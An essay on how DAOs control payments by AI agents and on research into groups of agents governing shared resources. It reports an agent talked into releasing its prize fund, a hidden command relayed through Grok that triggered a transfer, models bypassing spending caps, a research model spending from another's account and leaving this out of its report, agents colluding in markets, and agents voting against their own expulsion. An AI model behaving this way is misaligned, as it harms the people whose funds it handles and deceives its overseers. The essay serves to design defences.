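A bad vote does no financial damage until money leaves the treasury, so payment controls are the last chance to prevent the loss. They are also the main protection against someone who steals an agent's signing key and doesn't need a vote.

### From a vote to a payment

In most large DAOs, a smart contract, often the timelock, holds the main treasury, and nobody has a key to it. The contract pays out only when a proposal has gone through the voting contract. When someone tries to execute a proposal, the contracts check that it passed, that the delay is over, and that nobody has cancelled or already executed it. The payment also fails if the balance is too small, as the ENS working groups found. The contracts can't verify that the recipient did any work or that the price was fair.

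For everyday spending, the DAO usually votes to move a sum into a smaller wallet, and a person or an agent spends from it with a private key. Unless that wallet has its own spending limits, whoever has the key can spend everything in it.

The signatories on a bank account move money through the bank, which keeps a list of who may sign and can refuse a payment, query it or try to recall it. In February 2016, thieves used stolen credentials from Bangladesh's central bank to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment requests worth almost $1 billion. The New York Fed paid five of them, about $101 million, and held back the rest. Bangladesh recovered $20 million of that after a bank queried a misspelt name, but the other $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos. Despite serious mistakes, the banks blocked nearly 90% of the attempted theft.

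A blockchain has no bank that can reverse a payment. A payment on Ethereum becomes final in about 15 minutes, and after that the people who run the network can reverse it only by rewriting the ledger. They did this in 2016, after an attacker took 3.6 million ETH from an investment fund called The DAO. Some users rejected the change and kept the old ledger going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. A DAO that loses 100 ETH can't expect the same help. Theft is easier to stop when the token has an issuer. The company behind USDC, for example, can freeze the tokens at an address if it acts before the thief exchanges them.

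Pending payments are also visible to everyone, so traders can exploit the timelock that gives members time to object. Algithami warns that traders watch for pending transactions and profit by placing their own orders first. If a DAO votes to sell 1,000 ETH, traders learn about the sale days in advance.

### What each control can stop

| Control | How it works | Failure it covers | What gets past it |
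|---|---|---|---|
| Timelock | A payment waits for a fixed time after the vote | A bad vote that someone notices in time | Theft from a wallet that doesn't need a vote |
| Spending cap | The wallet refuses to pay more than a set total per day or month | A stolen key, or an agent that repeats a mistake | Steady losses below the cap |
| Approved recipients | The wallet pays only addresses on a list | A payment to a thief or a wrong address | An approved recipient who does no work |
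| Several signatures | For example, two of three key holders must sign | One stolen key or one dishonest signatory | Signatories who all believe the same lie |
| Instalments | The DAO pays for each stage after checking the last one | A recipient who takes the money and leaves | Poor work that passes the checks |
| Separate operating budgets | An agent's wallet holds only enough for, say, one month | Loss of the whole treasury through one agent | A DAO that keeps refilling a leaking wallet |

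Suppose a treasury holds 1,000 ETH and a contract limits payments to 20 ETH (2%) per day. If members take five days to notice a theft and stop it, the thief gets at most 100 ETH. With no cap, the thief can take all 1,000 ETH in one transaction, so noticing after five minutes is no better than noticing after five days. Software that watches the treasury constantly is therefore much more useful when there is a cap.

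The loss also depends on when the cap resets and what it is a percentage of. If a 2% daily cap resets at midnight, a thief who starts late in the evening can use six daily allowances in five days and take 12%. Basing the cap on the remaining balance instead of the original amount makes little difference over five days (9.6% instead of 10%). But if nobody notices the theft for 50 days, a cap based on the original amount lets the thief empty the treasury, while one based on the remaining balance leaves about 36% of it.

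A 2% cap would also spread a legitimate payment of 300 ETH over 15 days. Most organisations will want a separate route for large payments, with a full vote and a longer delay. An attacker who can win votes will use that route, so the cap mainly protects against stolen keys and malfunctioning agents.

Requiring several signatures helps only if the signatories check separately. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit required several people to approve transfers from its main reserve, but attackers stole about $1.5 billion from it in February 2025. They had altered the web page where the signatories reviewed transactions, so the signatories approved a transfer that looked routine. Three copies of an AI agent acting as signatories would have the same weakness even if the web page were accurate, because a text that fools one will probably fool the other two.

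### Agents that lost their money

Losses caused by an agent's bad judgement need a different remedy from losses caused by stolen access or faulty code.

Freysa was a game, opened in November 2024, in which players paid a fee for each message they sent to persuade an AI agent to release a prize fund. The agent had instructions never to give the money away, and most of the fees went into the fund. After 481 failed attempts, a player told the agent that its function for approving transfers was meant for incoming money, and then offered to donate $100. The agent approved the "donation" and paid out the entire fund of 13.19 ETH, about $47,000. The failure was one of judgement, since nobody had stolen a key and the payment function worked as intended. A cap on payments would have saved most of the money in an ordinary treasury, but it would have ruined this game by making the prize impossible to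 win.

AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost 55.5 ETH, about $106,000, in March 2025. According to its developer, an attacker got into the agent's control panel and queued two replies that made it send the money. A more capable model would not have helped, because the attacker didn't need to trick the model. A cap of 5 ETH a day would have limited the loss if nobody could change it from the same control panel.

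The best-documented loss of 2026 involved Lobstar Wilde, an agent that bought tokens on the Solana network and sent them to users. In February it gave away its entire holding of about 52 million tokens, nominally worth $441,000. SolanaFloor's *ai agent accidentally gifts entire 441 k memecoin holdings* summarises the explanation published by its developer, Nik Pash. A session reset had wiped the agent's conversation history, including its record of already owning the tokens. The agent inferred from its files that it should buy tokens and give them away. It bought a small amount, checked its balance and mistook the full 52 million for what it had just bought.

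The main cause was faulty software, which didn't save the agent's memory before the reset. The agent also showed poor judgement, because it could have noticed that a small purchase doesn't buy 52 million tokens at that price. A limit on the size of each gift would have protected against both mistakes. The true loss was probably well below $441,000, because the token was little traded and selling that many at once would have pushed the price down.

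In May 2026, an attacker took about $200,000 in tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. Bankr, a service that trades cryptocurrency on instructions given in ordinary language, had created the wallet automatically. The attacker posted a coded message, Grok decoded it in a public reply, and Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order to transfer 3 billion tokens, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. An earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers hadn't carried the block over to the new one. Grok should not have repeated the order, but the loss was mainly due to faulty code. The attacker returned 80% of the money.

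Later that month, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. The founder of SlowMist, a security firm, thought the attacker had again exploited the connection between Grok and Bankr. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that one victim instead suspected stolen keys, and that Bankr said malware was possible. Bankr halted all transactions and promised to refund the victims. The halt limited further losses, but it was possible only because one company ran the service.

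### How agents pay in 2026

One common system for payments by agents is x402, an open standard that the exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025. It is named after a code that web servers can use to mean "payment required". A payment works as follows:

1. The agent requests a paid service, and the server replies with a price and an address.
2. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount, and the agent repeats its request.
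3. The server, or a company working for it, checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain.
4. The server delivers the service.

This makes tiny payments practical, but the standard doesn't limit an agent's total spending, so an agent could spend $1,000 through a thousand valid $1 payments. The limit has to come from the wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists what a good agent wallet should support: spending caps, time limits, restrictions on assets and recipients, human approval above a certain amount, and a way to revoke the agent's access in an emergency. It recommends enforcing simple rules as close to the wallet as possible. It suggests other controls for judging whether a purchase makes sense, such as alerts about unusual activity and referral to a person.

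The agent should not be able to change its own limits. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of the ten frontier models they tested bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). A cap offers little protection if it is a setting the agent can edit or a sentence in its instructions.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates, in which a person states what an agent may buy. A shop can check the signature, but the wallet's permission is separate and may not match the mandate. Suppose a mandate allows one payment of $100 to a particular shop by Friday. The wallet could sign a transfer that names the shop, the amount and the deadline, which would match the mandate. If the wallet instead gives a payment contract an allowance of $100, the contract might, depending on how it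 works, send the money to someone else or take it after Friday. An unlimited allowance would also remove the $100 limit.

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) proves that a wallet's permission is compatible with a mandate only if it restricts the recipient, the total amount and the time of payment, and finds that current checks don't establish this. It offers a program that compares the permission with the mandate in microseconds, so a wallet could refuse to sign when they don't match.

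Even perfect enforcement protects funds only if the owner sets sensible limits. *APort Vault* (2026) tests agents under five payment policies. The loosest allows payments of up to $50,000 to anybody, so a transfer to a stranger counts as correct. A stricter policy allows payments of up to $1,000 to one approved recipient and requires an audit code and a safeguard against paying twice.

### B4mad: agents propose and spend, people vote

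B4mad runs five AI agents and has designed a DAO to fund them without letting them vote. Research-Rachmaninov outlined the idea in *DAO-Funded AI Agents* and the technical plan in *#B4mad DAO Integration* (2026). The contracts are on a test network, where tokens have no real value, so the plan shows the designers' intentions but not how well the design works.

Each month, the DAO votes on a sum for the agents, such as 1 ETH. After a timelock, for which the plan recommends 48 hours, the money goes to a budget wallet that needs two of three signatures. Brenner, the coordinating agent, then distributes it to the agents' own wallets, which have limits per payment, per day and per month. Brenner can spend 0.1 ETH at a time, 0.3 ETH a day and 1 ETH a month, while Brew, which writes summaries, can spend 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1 ETH. Spending beyond the budget needs a new proposal and vote.

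The structure is sensible because a stolen agent key exposes one small wallet instead of the treasury. But the limits are loose. Together they allow 2.4 ETH a month, or $4,800 at $2,000 per ETH, while Research-Rachmaninov's expected cost for the five agents is $360 to $780. An attacker who controlled all five could spend several times what the work requires without reaching any agent's limit, although a monthly allocation of 1 ETH would stop them before they spent the full 2.4 ETH.

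The plan's text and code also don't fully match. Under the text, goern, the human founder, always has to sign for the budget wallet. But the three keys belong to goern, Brenner and an emergency reserve, so Brenner's key and the emergency key would be enough without goern's. The sample code for tracking budgets relies on agents to report their own spending, and it never resets the monthly total. An honest agent would be unable to record any more spending after using up its first "monthly" budget, while an agent that reported nothing would never reach the limit. The separate limits in the agents' wallets would have to restrict spending instead.

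At first, one person, goern, controls most of the human votes. The plan gives goern 25% of the tokens and the wider community 10%, and the agents lend goern the votes from another 5%. This arrangement prevents the agents from voting themselves more money, but it does little to protect the treasury from goern.

Research-Rachmaninov also warns that agents can gradually expand their authority through a series of small proposals. A request to add one supplier or raise a limit by 10% looks harmless, but eight such increases in a row more than double the limit. The paper suggests putting the agents' powers in the charter and requiring a larger majority to change them.

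### People who cap the grants

A DAO can use the ledger to check that a payment arrived, but not that an applicant, such as an animal shelter, exists. Antonio Agostinelli's *Bounding Collusion in Capital Allocation DAOs via Subjective Human Oracles* proposes that charity DAOs send human inspectors to visit each applicant before the vote. Each inspector estimates how much money the applicant could use, and the median estimate becomes the maximum grant. If an applicant asks for $500,000 and the median is $12,000, members can vote to pay at most $12,000, however many tokens support the request.

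This would suit a DAO of AI agents, since a misleading proposal could fool every voter and still get no more than $12,000. But it also gives the inspectors part of the agents' authority, because an estimate of zero is a veto, and it gives attackers a reason to bribe the inspectors. If one of three inspectors estimates $500,000 and the others $12,000, the median is still $12,000, but if two estimate $500,000, that becomes the cap.

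One reply suggested that inspectors put down a deposit, which they would lose if someone proved them wrong. Taking a bribe would then be profitable only if the bribe were larger than the deposit multiplied by the chance of being caught. To deter a $5,000 bribe when that chance is one in four, the deposit would have to exceed $20,000. Agostinelli objected that even a $10,000 deposit for inspecting a $30,000 request would exclude honest volunteers in poorer countries.

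He proposed publishing the time and place of each inspection instead, so that local volunteers could come and take photographs. That would make bribery harder, but it would also let a fake shelter borrow dogs in time for the inspection. Another contributor suggested paying a randomly chosen gig worker $10 to $20 to visit and photograph something specific. This is cheap, hard to predict, and probably the most practical of the suggestions, though it's easier to show in a photograph that a shelter exists than how much money it needs.

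### Budgets, signatures and auditors

Legislatures control spending mainly by separating the people who approve it from the people who carry it out. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 prohibited the Crown from raising money without Parliament's consent, and the US Constitution allows withdrawals from the Treasury only under appropriations made by law. Legislatures typically approve a sum for a stated purpose and a limited period, after which the authority to spend it lapses. B4mad's monthly budgets follow the same pattern. In Anons DAO, the same agent can propose a payment, vote for it and receive it.

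In 1866 Britain added a further check, the Comptroller and Auditor General, an official who authorises the release of public money to departments and audits their accounts for Parliament. A smart contract can control the release of money very well, since it never releases more than the approved sum. An audit still needs someone who can look at what a department bought and judge whether it spent the money properly.

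Companies often require two signatures on large payments. The rule fails when a manager signs blank cheques for a colleague to use later. When two AI agents must sign a payment, the rule fails in the same way if their operator keeps both keys on the same server. The ledger would show two signatures, but one intruder could produce both.

An auditor should also have no stake in the result. Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. B4mad's plan has a similar but much smaller problem. It assigns the security audit to Romanov, one of the five agents, even though Romanov depends on the budget. Romanov also apparently wrote the rules it would be checking, since the plan's author is listed under the same nickname.

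Auditors of AI agents also need records that the agents can't alter. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that in June 2026, an OpenAI research model with no budget for a software test paid the fees from somebody else's account. It spent only test tokens with little real value, but it left the unauthorised spending out of its final report. OpenAI found the spending only in an audit three months later. A cap on the model's own wallet would not have prevented this, because the model had no wallet and spent from someone else's.

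*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) combines an audit with compensation. The company that provides an agent promises, for example, that the agent will never pay anyone outside an approved list, and puts down a deposit. Software records what the agent does and regularly stores a fingerprint of the record on a blockchain, so later changes can be detected. If a user complains and an independent verifier confirms that the promise was broken, a contract pays the user from the deposit.

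In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the agents recorded permissions and actions in a structured form. Both versions wrongly flagged about 7% of cases without a violation. The system works only for rules that a program can check, so it could enforce a list of recipients but not a promise to invest wisely. A dishonest provider could also provoke its own agent into breaking a promise and claim the deposit before the real victims do.

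### Many small payments

Most of these controls are meant to catch payments that are unusually large or go to the wrong place. Members can also drain a treasury slowly by approving modest grants to their own projects. Suppose the 1,000 ETH treasury pays two grants of 5 ETH each week. Each grant is only 0.5% of the treasury, far below the 2% daily cap, but the grants add up to 520 ETH in a year. Every grant passes a vote and goes to an approved recipient, so neither a timelock nor a second signature is likely to stop it.

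Members can gain by voting for grants even if the group loses. Suppose five members own a treasury equally. Each has a project that costs the treasury 10 ETH and is worth 8 ETH, but only to that member. Three of them agree to vote for each other's projects. Each of the three gains 8 ETH and pays a fifth of the 30 ETH cost, for a net gain of 2 ETH. The other two lose 6 ETH each, and the group has spent 30 ETH on projects worth 24 ETH. Buchanan and Tullock analysed this kind of vote trading, known as logrolling, in *The Calculus of Consent*.

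The temptation to spend from a common treasury grows with the size of the group, because each of *n* equal members pays only 1/*n* of a project's cost. Thomas Gilligan and John Matsusaka (1995) found that American states with more seats in their upper houses spent more per person, which fits this account, though states differ in many other ways. AI agents could trade votes for projects much faster than legislators, and agents with the same operator wouldn't need to negotiate.

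A limit on total losses suits this problem better than a limit on each payment. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a wallet with both. A transaction may lose at most *sV* + *f*, where *V* is the value going out, *s* is a permitted percentage and *f* is a small fixed allowance. The wallet also adds up losses over a session and blocks any transaction that would take the total above a budget. If *s* is 1% and *f* is $5, a $10,000 trade may lose up to $105 through fees and bad prices. With a session budget of $500, the wallet would allow four such losses and block the fifth.

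But this budget would not stop members from funding their own projects, because the wallet doesn't count payments to approved recipients, which are presumed legitimate, as losses. The wallet can cap what each recipient gets, but a member can register a second project under another name, just as an operator can register a second agent.

A rule could also bar members from voting on grants to themselves, but the three in the example don't need their own votes if enough friends vote for them. The rule also fails if a member hides their connection to a project. Software could compare all 104 grants in a year and flag recipients that send money to the same wallet, though a careful member could avoid leaving such a trail.

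An annual ceiling on all spending works even when nobody knows who owns which project. If the DAO can spend only 10% of its treasury each year, the grants can cost at most 100 ETH in the first year instead of 520, and about 59% of the treasury would remain after five years even if members wasted every payment. The ceiling would also restrict good projects. The members who profit from the grants would have a reason to raise it, so raising it should require a larger majority than approving a grant.

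## What groups of AI agents do when they govern themselves

Members who share a treasury have a similar problem to fishermen who share a lake. Each gains by taking more, but everyone shares the loss. Economists call a shared stock a common-pool resource when one person's use leaves less for others and it is hard to keep people out. Unlike a stock of fish, which replaces itself, a treasury recovers only through income such as interest, fees or the sale of seats.

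Economists long expected people to ruin such resources unless an outside authority stopped them. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected many cases in which the users had made rules of their own and kept them for generations. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, lists eight design principles that most long-lasting groups follow:

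1. The rules define who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. Members' benefits are roughly in proportion to their contributions, and the rules suit local conditions.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
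6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments accept the group's right to make its own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups handle local matters within bigger ones.

Failed groups followed very few of these principles. A study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal also found that those governed by farmers were in better repair, delivered more water and grew more crops than government systems, after allowing for differences such as size and terrain. This evidence is observational, so it can't prove that any single principle causes success.

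AI agents can easily monitor payments on a public ledger, but it is much harder to define membership clearly when an operator can copy a member.

### What talk and fines do for people

Ostrom also tested her ideas in the laboratory. Eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens per round, which they could put into a common pool or into an alternative with a fixed return. If *X* is the total number of tokens in the pool, the group's gain over the alternative was proportional to

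18*X* − *X*²/4

When players put in a total of *X* tokens, the group's gain is *X*(18 − *X*/4), which is highest at *X* = 36, where it equals 324. A player who puts in *x* tokens receives a share *x*/*X* of the gain, or *x*(18 − *X*/4). If the others' choices stay the same, the player does best where 18 − *X*/4 − *x*/4 = 0. When all eight players do this, each puts in 8 tokens, the total is 64, and the group's gain is 128, just under 40% of the maximum.

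People who couldn't talk did even worse. They reached 34% of the maximum with 10 tokens each, but only 21% with 25 tokens, which let them overuse the pool more. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) then compared groups that could talk, groups whose members could pay a fee to fine each other, and groups that could do both. The table shows the 25-token results from Ostrom's later summary of this research.

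| Rules | Share of maximum gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| A discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Imposed fines, no talk | 37% | 9% |
| Imposed fines, one discussion | 85% | 67% |
| A discussion, then a vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

When people could fine each other but not talk, they ended up worse off than without fines. They fined each other too often, and apparently also to retaliate against players they suspected of having fined them. Talking helped even though nobody enforced the promises. With 10 tokens each, groups that talked before every round reached 99% without any fines.

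These results are the human benchmark for AgentCity, the planned economy in which agents legislate and humans judge. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes the benchmark as 37% efficiency without communication, rising to 97–100% with repeated communication and self-imposed sanctions. Ostrom's summary doesn't support that description. The 37% comes from groups with imposed fines, and the groups that voted for their own fines reached 93%. Results near 100% came from groups with fewer tokens and no fines. An agent economy that reached 35% without rules would fall short of AgentCity's 37% benchmark but do better than both groups of people who couldn't talk.

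The 93% may also make self-government look better than it is, because it includes only groups that chose to adopt fines, and these may have been more cooperative from the start. Abatayo and Lynham (2016) later compared groups that voted for their rules with groups that had the same rules imposed on them, and found no difference in how much people took.

Talk does more than help a group find the joint strategy that earns the most. When Moir (1995) told players in a similar game what that strategy was, their behaviour changed for only one round. People also seem to need agreement, trust and a chance to criticise anyone who breaks a promise.

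### GovSim: most agents emptied the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that much of the later work on agents builds on. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. Starting from a full lake, the agents can take a total of 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely, but the fish population collapses if it falls below 5 tons. Two other versions replace the fish, one with pasture and the other with clean water.

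The researchers tested 15 models, with five runs of each version. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Most models never sustained it that long. The weakest models caught an average of 20 tons per agent before the lake collapsed, which means they took all 100 tons in the first month. *Re: Cooperate or Collapse*, a later reproduction of the study, largely confirmed these results.

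Communication reduced overuse by 21%, and about 62% of what the agents said was negotiation. Agents also did much better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Piatti and colleagues infer that most of the models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. If so, these agents had a different problem from Moir's players, who didn't change their behaviour for long even when they knew the best strategy.

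The models are now more than two years old, so their failure to do simple arithmetic about fish is weak evidence about current agents. A more lasting result comes from a test in which four agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less, but they had no power to punish it.

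Hugo Dante repeated Ostrom's 1992 laboratory experiment with language-model agents. Ruan and Zhang report that his five agents reached 100% efficiency when they had both agreements and sanctions, but failed when they could only communicate. Dante writes in *Behavior in Silico* that the agents reproduced the experiment's central results. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because in Ostrom's experiment, talking before every round more than tripled the gain for people with 25 tokens. If agents do fail with talk alone, a DAO shouldn't expect a discussion forum to restrain its members' spending.

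### Agents that write their own laws

The closest experiment to a DAO appeared in September 2026. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents write laws for their own fishery as short computer programs. Each round works as follows:

1. The agents fish. Each needs seven fish a round, and one that runs out of savings starves and leaves the game.
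2. They discuss the results, and each may propose a law that changes catch limits, fines, savings, the treasury or the list of members.
3. Software tests each law on a copy of the fishery and shows the voters a summary of its effects.
4. Laws that win a majority take effect and run again in every later round.

Rehm ran each condition 40 times, five times with each of eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen family and Mistral. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, but none of the strongest available that month. The main runs had extended reasoning switched off.

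When fish were plentiful, 75.0% of the communities with laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of those that could only talk. The difference could be chance, because it isn't statistically significant after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. A community could expel members and still count as a success, because deliberate removal doesn't count as starvation.

In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could support a catch of only 28 fish a round, enough to feed four of the community's five agents. Only one of the 40 communities with laws avoided starvation, and none of those without laws did. Expelling one agent while the lake was still full would have balanced supply and demand. But of the 118 expulsion bills that named the agents to be expelled, 91 would have removed two or more at once, and only one of those 91 passed.

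Across all conditions, laws to cap catches passed 35.4% of the time, while bills to expel an agent passed 1.6% of the time if the summary named that agent. In seven of the eight models, agents were also less likely to support their own bill if the summary revealed that it would remove them. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bills 85% of the time when they removed another agent and 3% of the time when they removed the author.

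Rehm then took one law from a run and varied when it would remove someone. When the removal was immediate and the summary named the victim, 8.3% of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen only in a later crisis, so that the test showed no effect, support rose to 54.7%. Two-thirds of the agents voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had noticed it. Showing agents the full code instead of a summary reduced support for both versions, but the delayed one remained far more popular.

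This is worrying for a DAO because an attacker could write a proposal that takes the treasury only after some future event. A checker that simulates the proposal before that event might list no payment, and even agents that read the code might be too lenient. But the test used only one law, about fishing, so nobody knows whether delay has the same effect on votes about money.

Adding one sentence to the prompt could change the agents' votes even more. In the harshest conditions, 34% of agents accepted their own removal without the extra sentence. A sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and an instruction to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%.

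Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when agents read a note that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 points when they read that the expelled agent would not survive. Rehm treats this as a sign that agents care more about procedure than about harm. But the proposed removal met none of the three requirements, so the agents that opposed it may have been applying the rules.

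Rehm also tried three changes to the harshest version:

- With extended reasoning, 27.5% of communities avoided starvation. Agents proposed more expulsions and passed more of them, and every successful community had reduced its membership.
- With 100 units in the treasury at the start, the rate was again 27.5%. Agents rarely proposed expulsions and mostly voted to share the money, and ten of the 11 successful communities kept all five members.
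- With one agent able to pass laws alone, the rate was 15.0%. Every expulsion bill passed, but the dictator enacted fewer laws than the assembly had.

A reserve seems the best of these options for a real organisation, because it gives members time to adjust without having to decide whom to expel. But if spending stays above income, a reserve only postpones the problem. A large reserve also attracts raiders.

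### Stopping a greedy outsider

*Restitution Over Deterrence* tests a way for agents to act against a greedy newcomer, which Piatti's agents lacked. With only social pressure to restrain it, one greedy agent could reduce the fish stock to zero in two or three rounds. When the other agents could vote to immediately return its catch to the lake, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs per condition.

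Expelling the outsider and returning its catch later both worked less well. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could partly restrain the outsider just by talking to it, so newer models may rely less on formal penalties. But an outsider in a DAO might be a simple program that doesn't respond to conversation.

Better reasoning doesn't reliably make agents more cooperative. *CoopEval* finds that recent models consistently act selfishly in games played only once, with or without extended reasoning. Selfishness is the best strategy in such games because nobody can retaliate later. The results of *Corrupted by Reasoning* are more troubling because its agents play repeatedly. In each round they choose between a group that can punish members and one that can't, then decide how much to contribute. Cooperation broke down or became unstable mainly among reasoning models.

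The design follows an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2006), in which most people first avoided the group that allowed punishment but nearly all eventually joined it. Rehm's results suggest that reasoning may help more when agents can pass binding laws, because an agent that understands the problem can restrain everyone at once. In a voluntary scheme, the same agent may notice that it can leave the contributing to others.

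Punishment can also escalate. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* lists "punishment cascades" and failures of repair as risks for groups of agents. Ostrom's players had a similar problem when they could fine each other but not talk. Agents that react automatically could exchange hundreds of fines before an operator noticed.

Most of these games also tell agents exactly how their actions affect their rewards. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) removes these explicit rewards because people often cooperate without knowing the full payoffs. A DAO member deciding on a software grant similarly cannot look up how much the treasury will gain.

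### Simulated towns and parliaments

*Project Sid* (2024), by the start-up Altera, put up to about 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. In one experiment with 29 agents, a law required members to pay a fifth of their goods in tax at set times. Altera planted a few agents to argue for or against the tax, and a manager turned members' comments into amendments for a vote. The planted agents influenced both the amendments and how much tax members later paid. This suggests that a few committed members can influence a group's laws, though Altera had chosen both the topic and the agents who campaigned on it.

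In *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025), Srinivasan and Patapati gave agents invented life histories and hidden agendas, and had them deliberate, pass laws and hold elections during crises. They report that a written charter combined with a mediator made agents less likely to put their own power above the public good. But the elections had no executable consequences, as Rehm points out, so agents could easily vote for fair rules without losing anything.

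In the harshest version of Rehm's experiment, only one bill to expel several agents at once passed. The agent that wrote it was among the four it named, and three of those four voted for it. Theirs was also the only community in that version to avoid starvation. This support was unusual, as agents named in such bills voted for them only 6% of the time.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) presents case studies in which agents exploited unequal power or misled others about the facts. These case studies show that agents can behave this way, but not how often they do. The overuse of shared resources is much better established, because different researchers have found it with different models. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) also reports it among agents that share an energy supply.

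### Collusion in markets

Agents sometimes cooperate at the expense of someone outside the group. Suppose two agents sell the same product, have no costs, and face a price equal to 120 minus their total output. If they compete, each produces 40, the price is 40, and each earns 1,600. If they agree to produce only 30 each, the price rises to 60 and each earns 1,800, but customers pay more per unit and get fewer units.

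Either agent could cheat by producing 45. It would earn 225 more that round, for a total of 2,025, but if the other then went back to competing, it would earn 200 less in every later round. Keeping the agreement pays if the chance of another round is always above about 53%. Agents that expect to meet often can therefore collude without a contract or an explicit promise.

Models collude without being told to. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites two 2024 studies, by Fish and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, in which agents reached collusive outcomes or divided up markets on their own. Simpler pricing programs had already learned to collude in work by Calvano and colleagues (2020), so collusion doesn't depend on language.

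*Institutional AI* (2026) compares two remedies for collusion in a simulated market where agents choose how much to produce. In the first version, the agents are ungoverned and maximise profit. In the second, they also receive a written constitution that forbids collusion and market division. In the third, software checks for signs of collusion, such as unusually strong specialisation, and moves suspected agents from "clear" to "under review" to "penalised". Agents that change their behaviour can be rehabilitated.

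The enforced penalties reduced the incidence of collusion from 50% to 5.6%, while the written prohibition made no reliable difference. This is strong evidence against relying on a charter's text alone, at least when the operator has also told the agents to maximise profit. The penalties worked because they reduced the profit the agents were trying to maximise. They would presumably work less well against agents that learned to hide the signs the software is built to detect.

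If the agents in the market had voted on their own rules, they would have had little reason to adopt such penalties, because collusion benefits the members of a cartel. A DAO has the same problem when its members sell services to it. Suppose ten member agents could each audit a contract for 2 ETH, but they all agree to quote at least 5. The treasury then overpays by at least 3 ETH per audit, and the members who could vote to investigate have little reason to, because they take turns doing the audits.

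Members could also make such an agreement outside the DAO's channels, where its charter doesn't apply. A DAO that monitors only its own forum and ledger could miss a faction formed elsewhere.

### Why sanctions may bind agents less

Expulsion is a serious punishment for a farmer who needs water from a shared canal, but an AI agent may lose almost nothing by it. Suppose membership of a DAO earns an agent 1 ETH a month, and the agent has a chance to steal 10 ETH. The threat of expulsion is enough to deter it only if it would otherwise have stayed for more than ten months. The theft is profitable if the agent's operator plans to retire it next month, or can buy another seat under a new name for 0.01 ETH.

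Ostrom observed that users with many alternatives may exhaust one resource and move on to the next. Fishing companies with large fleets can do this more easily than villagers with small boats, and software can do it more easily still. The fishing experiments don't give agents another lake to move to, and an agent expelled from Rehm's community can't return under a new identity, so the experiments may make expulsion look more effective than it would be in practice.

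Disposable identities should weaken collusion too, since an agent can cheat its partners and then disappear. But this doesn't help when one operator runs all the colluding agents, because they have no reason to cheat each other.

Another weakness of fines is that the operator pays for what the agent does. An agent has no use for money unless its instructions give it one. Agents in the experiments did respond to penalties, as the fall in collusion shows, and most of Rehm's models voted to protect their own membership. But their willingness to be removed ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on a sentence in the prompt, so an operator could probably get an agent to ignore a DAO's penalties by adding a sentence to its prompt.

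AgentCity therefore passes penalties on to the human owner, who can change the agent's instructions or stop it. This works only if the organisation knows who the owner is and can collect the money. It is also slow, because an owner who checks an agent once a day may not learn of the first fine until the agent has broken the same rule a hundred times.

Medieval merchants had a similar problem with strangers who could leave town without paying. The economic historian Avner Greif describes how courts sometimes seized the goods of other merchants from the debtor's home town, which gave the town a reason to make its members pay. A DAO could likewise hold all of an operator's agents liable for what one of them does. Greif argues that the medieval system declined partly because towns grew and merchants could more easily lie about where they came from. Operators can already hide that their agents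 belong together by registering them under separate names.

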